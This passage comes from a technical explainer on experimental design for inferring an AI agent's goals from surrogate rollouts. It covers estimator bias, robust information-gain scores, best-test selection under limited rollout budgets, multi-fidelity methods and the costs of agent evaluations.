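The rule works even if the surrogates return only samples, because the plug-in estimate is too high on average and a held-out classifier's score is too low, so their averages give upper and lower bounds. At 20 rollouts per goal, these bounds put test A between 0.26 and 0.30 bits, but test B's upper bound is 0.68 bits, so test B could still rank above test A. At 200 rollouts, test A ranks first, because its lower bound is about 0.28 bits and test B's upper bound is 0.10 bits.

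Dinkel and colleagues report a contrastive lower bound and a nested Monte Carlo upper bound for 12 ways of deforming a metal specimen to learn seven properties of the material. Both bounds use 1,000 sampled sets of properties. The table shows six of the 12 deformations.

| Loading | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.66 nats | 26.19 nats |
| 5 | 6.42 nats | 11.68 nats |
| 10 | 6.34 nats | 17.68 nats |
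| 11 | 5.84 nats | 12.60 nats |
| 8 | 4.91 nats | 5.70 nats |
| 1 | 1.10 nats | 1.17 nats |

The lower bound cannot exceed ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, so the top loadings have similar lower bounds just below that limit, while their upper bounds are far apart. The same loading ranks first by both bounds, but loading 5 ranks second by the lower bound and fourth by the upper.

If noise is ignored, the rule eliminates five of the 12 loadings, whose upper bounds are below 6.66, but it cannot choose among the other seven. The researchers treat loading 9 as the right answer when measuring their method's success rate. Both estimates support that choice, but the bounds do not prove it. In another of their problems, which compares four ways of ventilating a patient's lungs, a million samples were enough to separate the best option, which lies between 7.34 and 7.36 nats, from the next, which lies between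 7.13 and 7.14.

### Scores that allow for a wrong model

Even with accurate estimates, tests can be ranked in the wrong order if the prior or the surrogates are wrong. Go and Isaac illustrate this with two blood tests for a disease. The first almost never misses the disease but gives a false alarm for half of healthy patients. The second is wrong 18.4% of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease. If half the patients have the disease, both tests have an EIG of 0.31 bits. If only 40% have it, I calculate 0.28 bits for the first and 0.30 for the second, and at 60% the order reverses. A doctor who is unsure of the prior and wants to avoid the worst case would choose the second.

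Their robust EIG scores each experiment by its worst case over priors within a KL divergence of ε from the original. The exact worst case is hard to find, so they replace the EIG with a linear approximation around the original prior. The calculation then needs only the information that each sampled goal contributes, and requires no extra rollouts. Larger values of ε give more weight to the goals that contribute least. The result is never below the true worst case and exceeds it by at most ε.

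That margin can hide the whole effect. In test A, both goals contribute 0.278 bits, so the approximate worst case is 0.278 bits for every ε, but the true EIG is only 0.105 bits when the prior weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The method also assumes that the surrogates are right.

Go and Isaac also tried using the robust score to correct for sampling error. In a problem about dividing participants between two groups, the variational nested estimator with 30 inner samples greatly overestimated the scores of some experiments. Setting ε to 0.1 lowered those scores without making the others less accurate. In a second problem, ε = 0.01 tightened the upper and lower bounds, but ε = 0.1 pushed the upper bound below the true value and the lower bound above it. With MINE, ε = 0.1 also changed which experiment ranked first. It would be hard for a tester who doesn't know the true scores to tell whether a given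 ε improves the estimates.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, allow errors in the surrogates as well. An imaginary opponent may change the joint distribution of goals and outcomes, within a limit on the average KL divergence. The resulting score has a setting α between 0 and 1. Near 1 it is approximately

robust score ≈ EIG − ((1 − α)/2) × variance of the log ratio (in nats)

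For test A with α = 0.9, the penalty is about 0.02 bits. As α falls to 0, the opponent can make every experiment worthless. Under the theory, the tester should also raise each likelihood to the power α when updating. With α = 0.5, seeing the agent end at the coin in test A would raise the weight on that goal from 0.5 to 0.67 instead of 0.8.

The researchers simulated an experiment on two groups in which the outcomes varied more than the model assumed. With the best experiment for each α, the typical error of the final estimates fell from 0.106 at α = 1 to 0.073 at α = 0.237. With randomly chosen experiments, it fell from 0.109 to 0.090, so part of the gain came from the gentler updating. Changing α can also drastically change which experiment is chosen. In a version with 100 participants, the best design under the ordinary criterion had 41 in the first group, while the best under the robust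 criterion had none there when α was 0.147 or lower. The tester has to choose α by judging how far to trust the surrogates.

This score still requires nested sampling and has its own bias. Abdulsamad and colleagues therefore choose experiments at random, favouring those with higher estimated scores, and prove a lower bound on the average true score that holds with high probability. The proof requires limits on how sharply the likelihood ratios vary, and the number of inner samples must grow in proportion to the number of outer samples. In a problem with ten settings and 16 inner samples, an ordinary search fell short of the best possible score by 0.327 on average with 16 outer samples and by 0.282 with 256. The randomised method fell short by 0.077 and 0.018. Some of the difference may come from the noisy gradients that the ordinary search followed, but the ordinary method also did worse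 in a problem where it could check every option.

*Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (Shen and Huan, 2026) subtracts a penalty for variation across outcomes in how much an experiment reveals. This would favour the fork test over the door test, which usually reveals nothing. Test A would incur no penalty, because both of its outcomes reveal 0.278 bits. Estimating the variance requires further inner averages, which add bias terms that also differ between experiments.

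Another approach avoids nested sampling. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the EIG that depend only on covariances and on Fisher information, which measures how sharply a probability density changes. The bounds equal the EIG when the model is linear and everything is normally distributed. They require smooth densities for both the unknown and the outcome, so they don't apply if the goals form a short list or the outcomes are discrete, like the cells in test B. They could apply to a continuous range of goals and a continuous measurement, such as a robot's final position.

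The bounds may still be loose for the tests that separate goals well. Suppose the goals form two tight clusters, and runs end around −3 for one and +3 for the other, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The EIG is about 0.99 bits, but the lower and upper bounds are 0.03 and 1.66 bits, because a distribution with two separate peaks is far from normal. The guarantee also assumes that the covariances are known, so estimating them from a few runs brings sampling error back.

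### What a wrong order costs

If the tester runs test B instead of test A, they use up one real test and miss the 0.278 bits that test A would have provided on average. The posterior is still valid as long as the likelihoods are right, because Bayes' rule doesn't require the test to have been a good choice.

Estimation error can do much more damage if the tester also uses the rollout counts as likelihoods. Suppose the real agent finishes in a cell that a surrogate never reached in 20 rollouts. The count gives that outcome a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule eliminates the surrogate's goal, and no later evidence can restore it. But the surrogate's true probability of finishing there could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level, because an outcome with that probability would be absent from 20 rollouts about one time in 20.

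In test B, the counts would eliminate the true goal 22% of the time, because the surrogate for the true goal misses any particular cell in all 20 rollouts with probability 0.67, and the other surrogate reaches it at least once with probability 0.33. In another 45% of cases, neither surrogate would have reached the cell, and the posterior would be undefined. Tests with many rare outcomes are the ones that plug-in scores overrate most, and they are also the most likely to eliminate the true goal in this way.

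Adding one imaginary run per goal to every cell prevents zero weights. If one surrogate reached the cell once and the other never did, the weights become 0.67 and 0.33 instead of 1 and 0. The evidence is still spurious, but later tests can overturn it. The robust update of Abdulsamad and colleagues doesn't prevent zero weights, since zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

Fresh rollouts give better likelihood estimates than the rollouts used to rank the tests. A test may have ranked first partly because its surrogates happened to behave differently from one another in the ranking rollouts, and reusing those counts would treat that chance difference as evidence about the real agent. Estimation is also easier once the real outcome is known, because the tester needs only the probability of that outcome under each goal.

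## Dividing a limited number of rollouts among goals, tests and rounds

A full comparison needs one batch of rollouts for every combination of test and goal. With ten tests, four goals and 20 rollouts per combination, the tester has to make 800 runs. This is easy for a simple game but can be expensive for a language-model agent.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on standard tasks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is $1.84 per run, or about $1,470 for 800. Longer runs cost much more. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.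 At that price, 800 runs would cost $40,000.

The program that connects a model to its tools also affects the price. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 per run with one program and $1.86 with another, mostly because the provider could reuse different amounts of the input from its cache. But a tester can't simply switch to the cheaper program, because a surrogate should use the same program as the tested agent.

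### How much identical runs differ

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent program and model 52 times each on one task, improving code that predicts flight delays. They scored each result by how often it ranked a delayed flight above a punctual one. In the median pairing, the standard deviation between runs that followed the task's rules was 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095. When pairings were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the pairings apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

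Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. Each agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results on individual tasks varied far more. In five attempts, one agent would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on 37% of them. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes a model that scored 0.80 on an office task in one run and 0.10 in another.

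Some of this variation comes from outside the agent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, time limits and changes in external services among the causes. Variation from any source makes the outcome harder to predict even when the goal is known, so it lowers a test's EIG and the tester needs more rollouts to measure that EIG.

### Finding the best test without measuring every test well

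The tester only needs to know which test is best. Suppose the scores are unbiased log ratios with a standard deviation of 0.8 bits per rollout, as for test A earlier. For the gap between two tests to be twice its standard error, each test needs about 5.12/gap² rollouts in total across all goals. A gap of 0.4 bits takes 32 rollouts per test, and a gap of 0.1 bits takes 512. The tester can therefore rule out a clearly inferior test with far fewer rollouts than one that is close to the best.

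Now suppose the best of ten tests has an EIG of 0.5 bits, the second best has 0.4, and the other eight have 0.1 each. The table shows three ways of dividing 800 rollouts.

| Rollouts for the best test and its rival | Rollouts for each other test | Chance of choosing the best test |
|---|---|---|
| 80 each | 80 | 78% |
| 320 each | 20 | 84% |
| 240 each | 40 | 90% |

The second row follows optimal computing budget allocation, a method from simulation research. It gives each test except the leader rollouts in proportion to its noise variance divided by the square of its gap from the leader. The rival therefore gets 16 times as many rollouts as each weak test, and a related formula gives the leader about as many as the rival. The rule assumes a large budget. With only 20 rollouts each, one of the eight weak tests too often looks best by luck, so the third row does better.

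The tester doesn't know the gaps in advance, so practical methods start with a few rollouts everywhere and use the results to decide where to add more:

- Successive elimination gives every remaining test the same number of new rollouts, then drops any test whose upper confidence limit is below the leader's lower limit. A variant called successive halving drops the worse half after each round, which makes it easier to stay within a fixed budget.
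- An upper-confidence rule gives the next rollout to the test with the highest sum of its estimated score and a multiple of its uncertainty. A test can get more rollouts because it looks good or because the tester knows little about it.
- A rule called LUCB, for "lower and upper confidence bounds", adds rollouts to both the leader and its strongest challenger. It stops when the leader's lower limit is above the challenger's upper limit. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited*, build on this rule.

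A tester who starts with too few rollouts per test can eliminate the best one. In the example, if the tester gives every test 40 rollouts and then splits the other 400 between the top two, the tester drops the best test about one time in 20. The limits also have to be wider than for a single comparison, because a tester who checks many tests after every batch has many chances to be misled by noise.

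### An upper-confidence rule in gridworlds

The group that built the jail environment had already tried adaptive allocation on a similar problem. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024), the learner again chooses where an expert starts in a small grid and infers the expert's rewards from the full trajectory. The starting squares correspond to tests and the possible rewards to goals.

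The researchers used two kinds of grid: a 6 × 6 version of the jail environment and a 7 × 7 grid in which every square had its own random reward.

To score a starting square, the learner drew 20 possible rewards from its current posterior and simulated two trajectories for each. It then averaged the log of a ratio: the trajectory's likelihood under the reward that produced it, divided by its average likelihood under all 20 rewards, including that one. The researchers call this nested Monte Carlo, but it is a contrastive lower bound and cannot exceed log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits.

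The adaptive version worked as follows:

1. Simulate the same small number of trajectories from every square.
2. Treat each trajectory's log ratio as a noisy measurement of that square's EIG. Combine the measurements with a normal prior to get a mean and a standard deviation for each square.
3. Simulate the next trajectory from the square with the highest value of the mean plus three standard deviations.
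4. Update that square's mean and standard deviation, and repeat until the budget runs out.

In the grid with random rewards, adaptive allocation left less uncertainty about the rewards than uniform allocation with the same budget. Uniform allocation needed about twice the budget to match it. In both grids, the methods based on EIG did better than random choice and two entropy-based scores. One of the entropy-based scores again sent the expert to the jail every time.

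Halving the number of rollouts saved little time in this study. At equal budgets, choosing a square took 6.6 seconds with the adaptive rule and 6.2 without it, but drawing possible rewards from the posterior took about 20 seconds either way. The same reduction would be worth much more to a tester who pays $1.84 or $50 per rollout.

The advantage may also grow with the number of tests. In an initial check on larger grids, Bajgar and colleagues spread a quarter of the budget over all the squares and increased the rest only in proportion to the grid's width. This tended to work as well as uniform allocation with a budget that grew with the grid's area.

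They also found that a full trajectory was more informative than a single action from one chosen square. Asking for one action from each of several separately chosen squares, as many as the trajectory had steps, was more informative than the trajectory. A tester who can easily start the real agent anywhere may therefore learn more from several short tests than from one long one.

### Adaptive allocation with biased scores

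The upper-confidence rule in the gridworld study assumes that the average of a square's measurements converges to its true EIG. The usual guarantees for successive elimination and LUCB need the same assumption. If the score is biased, these methods can reject the best test with high confidence.

With five rollouts per goal, the plug-in estimate averages 0.40 bits for test A and 0.90 bits for test B, the worthless open arena. A rule that keeps the higher-scoring half of the tests after this round would almost always eliminate test A, and later rollouts could not reverse that.

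An upper-confidence rule would eventually recover, because test B's high score would bring it more rollouts, which would reduce the score's bias until test A scored higher. By then, the tester would have used many rollouts on a worthless test. The rule protects less against scores that are too low, such as those from a poorly trained classifier, because a test with a low score gets few new rollouts to correct it.

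Adaptive allocation can also give different biases to tests that would otherwise have the same bias. Suppose the tester has two copies of test B, and gives one 20 rollouts per goal and the other 200. Their average plug-in scores are 0.68 and 0.10 bits, even though the tests are identical. The tester can compare them fairly by calculating both scores from 20 rollouts per goal, averaging the second score over many random subsets of the larger sample.

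### Treating the number of rollouts as a level of accuracy

Another solution is to include the bias in the confidence limits. Multi-fidelity best-arm identification is the problem of finding the best of several options when each can be measured at different levels of accuracy, or fidelities. Measurements that take fewer resources have a larger possible bias. Here, a fidelity is a number of rollouts R, and one measurement is a complete EIG estimate based on R rollouts per goal. The compute needed for a measurement grows in proportion to R, and the limit on its bias shrinks roughly as 1/R.

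The algorithms need to know that limit in advance. For plug-in estimates with C possible outcomes, the average estimate is never below the true EIG and never exceeds it by more than

log₂(1 + (C − 1)/R) bits

This follows from the earlier result that a KL divergence is at most the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared distance. The average chi-squared distance between R observed outcomes and their true distribution is (C − 1)/R, which limits the error in each goal's entropy. The error in the pooled entropy can only lower the EIG estimate. For test B at 200 rollouts per goal, the limit is 0.32 bits, about three times the actual bias of 0.10. For test A, which has only two outcomes, the limit is 0.07 bits at 20 rollouts.

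Wang and colleagues calculate a confidence interval at each fidelity, widen it on both sides by the bias limit, and use the tightest limits. A tester using plug-in estimates doesn't need to raise the upper limit, because the bias is never negative. The tester can drop a test after a few rollouts if even its inflated score is clearly below the leader's lower limit.

Poiani, Degenne and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification*, worked out how cheap this search can be. They proved that any method whose chance of a wrong answer is at most δ must have an average cost of at least

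C* × ln(1/(2.4δ))

where C* measures the difficulty of the problem. Reducing the allowed error rate from 5% to 1% therefore raises the minimum cost by about 76%. To find C*, one looks for the division of spending that best separates the true situation from the most similar one with a different winner. The researchers also designed an algorithm that gradually shifts its spending towards the most informative measurements for their cost. They proved that its cost matches the minimum as δ approaches zero. This guarantee may not hold at ordinary error rates, although the algorithm also had the lowest costs in their experiments with δ = 0.01.

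One of their examples has five options. The best has a true value of 0.6, and the other four have true values of 0.5. A precise measurement uses ten times as much of the budget as a rough one. Rough measurements average 0.1 too low, but the algorithm is given only that their bias is at most 0.1 in either direction. Rough measurements of a weaker option average 0.4, so its true value is at most 0.5, and the algorithm can reject it without measuring it precisely. Rough measurements of the best option average 0.5, so its true value could be as low as 0.4, and precise measurements are needed to show that it is above 0.5. The ideal strategy spends 62% of the budget on precise measurements of the best option and the rest on rough measurements of the other four.

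A tester might likewise use small samples to reject weak tests and save large ones for the test that looks best. Poiani and colleagues proved that with only two options, using one fidelity for each is almost always ideal. They left open whether this holds for more options and found no easy way to calculate the right fidelity. They also reported an error in Wang and colleagues' proofs and cases where Wang and colleagues' algorithms may never stop.

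The theory assumes that every measurement uses a new set of rollouts. A tester can do better by adding 20 rollouts to an existing 20 and basing the estimate on all 40.

### Cheap estimates that improve with use

A classifier trained on rollouts also gives a biased score that takes little compute, and its bias shrinks as it gets more data. *Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with two sources of information, an unbiased source and a biased one that uses fewer resources per measurement and improves each time it is used. The algorithm starts with the biased source. Once random error is small enough, it checks whether a few more measurements from that source would lower the upper bound on the bias enough to be worthwhile. If not, it takes a measurement from the unbiased source. For any option, the extra biased measurements never use more resources in total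 than one unbiased measurement.

The method was tested on four ways of prompting a language model. The cheap source was a weak automated judge, and the expensive source, which cost 500 times as much, was a check against known answers. The table shows the regret, calculated by multiplying each measurement's cost by how far the measured option fell short of the best, then adding the results.

| Method | Average regret |
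|---|---|
| Continues with the cheap source while it is improving | 4,023 |
| Same method without the extra cheap measurements | 5,201 |
| Assumes a fixed bias | 5,359 |
| Expensive source only | 5,083 |

The standard errors are between 247 and 290, so the improvement is probably real. But the researchers chose the formula for the judge's errors and gave the algorithm a valid limit on them, whereas a tester rarely knows how quickly a classifier will improve. The theory also assumes that using the judge on one option doesn't improve it for the others, so it doesn't cover a single classifier trained on all the tests. Regret isn't quite the right measure for a tester either, because simulating a poor test does no harm beyond using up rollouts.

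### Combining cheap and expensive simulations

Coons and Huan (2025), in *A Multi-fidelity Estimator of the Expected Information Gain*, use cheap simulations to reduce noise without adding bias. They run an expensive simulator a few times and a cheap one many times, with some of the same random inputs for both. In its simplest form, the estimate is

expensive average + a × (cheap average over many samples − cheap average over the shared samples)

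If the shared samples happen to score high in the fast simulator, they probably do in the slow one too, and the term in brackets corrects for this. That term is zero on average, so an inaccurate fast simulator doesn't bias the result. The tester uses pilot runs to choose the value of a that minimises the variance.

The saving depends on how closely the two simulators' scores are correlated. If the faster simulator takes almost no compute and the correlation is 0.9, the variance falls to 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its original value. At a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 75%.

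Coons and Huan compared their method with ordinary nested Monte Carlo, using the same amount of computation for each. On a small benchmark, their method's variance was about 8 times lower, and up to 22 times lower when the simulators also shared the inner samples. They then looked for the best position for a pressure sensor in an air flow. The most detailed simulation took about 30 minutes and the coarsest took two seconds, but the correlations with the most detailed version were still between 0.88 and 0.995. The best version of the method reduced the variance by a factor of 70 on average over 875 positions, and by 233 at the best position. The new estimates separated the leading positions much more clearly than nested Monte Carlo, which had made them hard to tell apart. The pilot runs added less than 2% to the computing time.

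The method has the same average as the estimator that needs more compute, so it keeps the upward bias of nested Monte Carlo. Its estimates can therefore be very consistent but in the wrong order.

For an agent, the faster simulator might be a smaller model or a planner that looks fewer steps ahead. Its scores may not correlate highly with the full agent's because an early difference in actions can change the rest of the run. Coons and Huan's derivation also assumes that outcomes vary continuously with the random noise, which is not true of discrete actions. The correction still works for them if the tester can calculate both scores from matched samples. Coons and Huan suggest making a faster version by using fewer inner samples, which avoids diverging runs but reduces the number of probability calculations rather than rollouts.

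### Sharing random seeds across goals

A random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that a simulation uses. If the tester runs every goal's surrogate with the same set of seeds, doors open at the same times and objects appear in the same places for all of them. Differences between their outcomes are then less likely to be due to chance.

In test B, two surrogates that wander in the same way finish in the same cell whenever they share a seed. Their outcome counts are identical, so the plug-in estimate is 0 bits even with one rollout per goal. With independent seeds, the estimate averages 0.98 bits.

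This benefit disappears if the surrogates use the random numbers differently. Runs of language models are especially hard to match. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Results varied even at temperature zero, which should always select the most likely next word, because of small numerical differences in how the hardware processes requests.

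Matched runs are not independent, so a tester who shuffles the goal labels to check for spurious information should swap them only among runs with the same seed. The tester also shouldn't use how often matched runs differ as the score. If one surrogate turned left whenever the other turned right, and each turned left half the time, every pair would differ, but a single run of the real agent would reveal nothing about its goal.

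### Reweighting one goal's rollouts for another

If the tester can read action probabilities, they can also use rollouts from one goal's surrogate to estimate the behaviour of another goal's surrogate. They weight each run by its probability under the second goal divided by its probability under the first. The environment's terms cancel, as before. This could be useful if the tester thinks of a fifth goal after simulating the first four.

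The weights quickly become too uneven as runs get longer. In the earlier two-junction level, where the surrogates turn towards the coin with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a run in which the coin-seeker turns away from the coin both times gets a weight of 16, and one in which it turns towards the coin both times gets 0.06. The average squared weight is 3.25 for one junction and is multiplied by 3.25 for each further junction. After ten junctions it is about 131,000, so 1,000 reweighted runs are worth less than a hundredth of a run from the right surrogate.

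Small differences have the same effect over many steps. If one surrogate jumps on 55% of steps and the other on 45%, the average squared weight is about 52 after 100 steps and 400 million after 500.

Pooling runs from several surrogates is safer. With equal numbers of runs from K goals, the tester can weight each run by its probability under one goal divided by its average probability under all K, so no weight can exceed K. This works only for goals in the pool, and in long runs, nearly all the weight for a goal goes to its own surrogate's runs.

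### Keeping rollouts after a real test

A real test changes the tester's weights on the goals, but not how an agent with a given goal would behave in the remaining tests. The tester can therefore keep all the rollouts and recalculate the scores with the new weights. Five rounds of testing then need 800 rollouts instead of 4,000, which at $1.84 per rollout costs about $1,470 instead of $7,360.

For example, the earlier sample of 20 rollouts per goal in test A gave a plug-in estimate of 0.28 bits with equal weights. If a real test has moved the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, the same counts give an estimate of 0.19 bits for running test A next, and the true value is 0.18 bits.

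This works only if the agent doesn't learn or remember anything between tests. If it does, the tester needs new rollouts from surrogates that have been through the same earlier tests. Stored rollouts can also become outdated if the surrogate runs on a hosted model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that a provider can change the software behind a model's name at any time.

When the goals are samples from a continuous range, keeping the rollouts also means keeping the sampled goals and updating their weights. This works until a few goals have nearly all the weight. Bajgar and colleagues instead drew new rewards after every demonstration, which was the slowest part of their procedure.

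Reusing rollouts also preserves their errors. A test that got a high score by chance in the first round will tend to be overrated in later rounds too. The tester can reduce this problem by adding new rollouts in each round for the tests still under consideration.

The best way to divide these new rollouts among the goals depends on the estimator. With exact log ratios, the estimate has the lowest variance when each goal's share is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its log ratios. For example, if four goals have weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and equal standard deviations, dividing 80 rollouts in proportion to the weights gives less than half the variance of an equal split.

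The tester also has to consider the bias from plug-in counts. If the goals produce similar outcomes, this bias is smallest when each goal's share of the rollouts is proportional to √(w(1 − w)), where w is the goal's weight. In the same example, the likely goal gets 27 of the 80 rollouts and each of the others gets about 18, which is close to an equal split. Unlikely goals also need enough rollouts that a zero count doesn't wrongly rule them out after the next real test.
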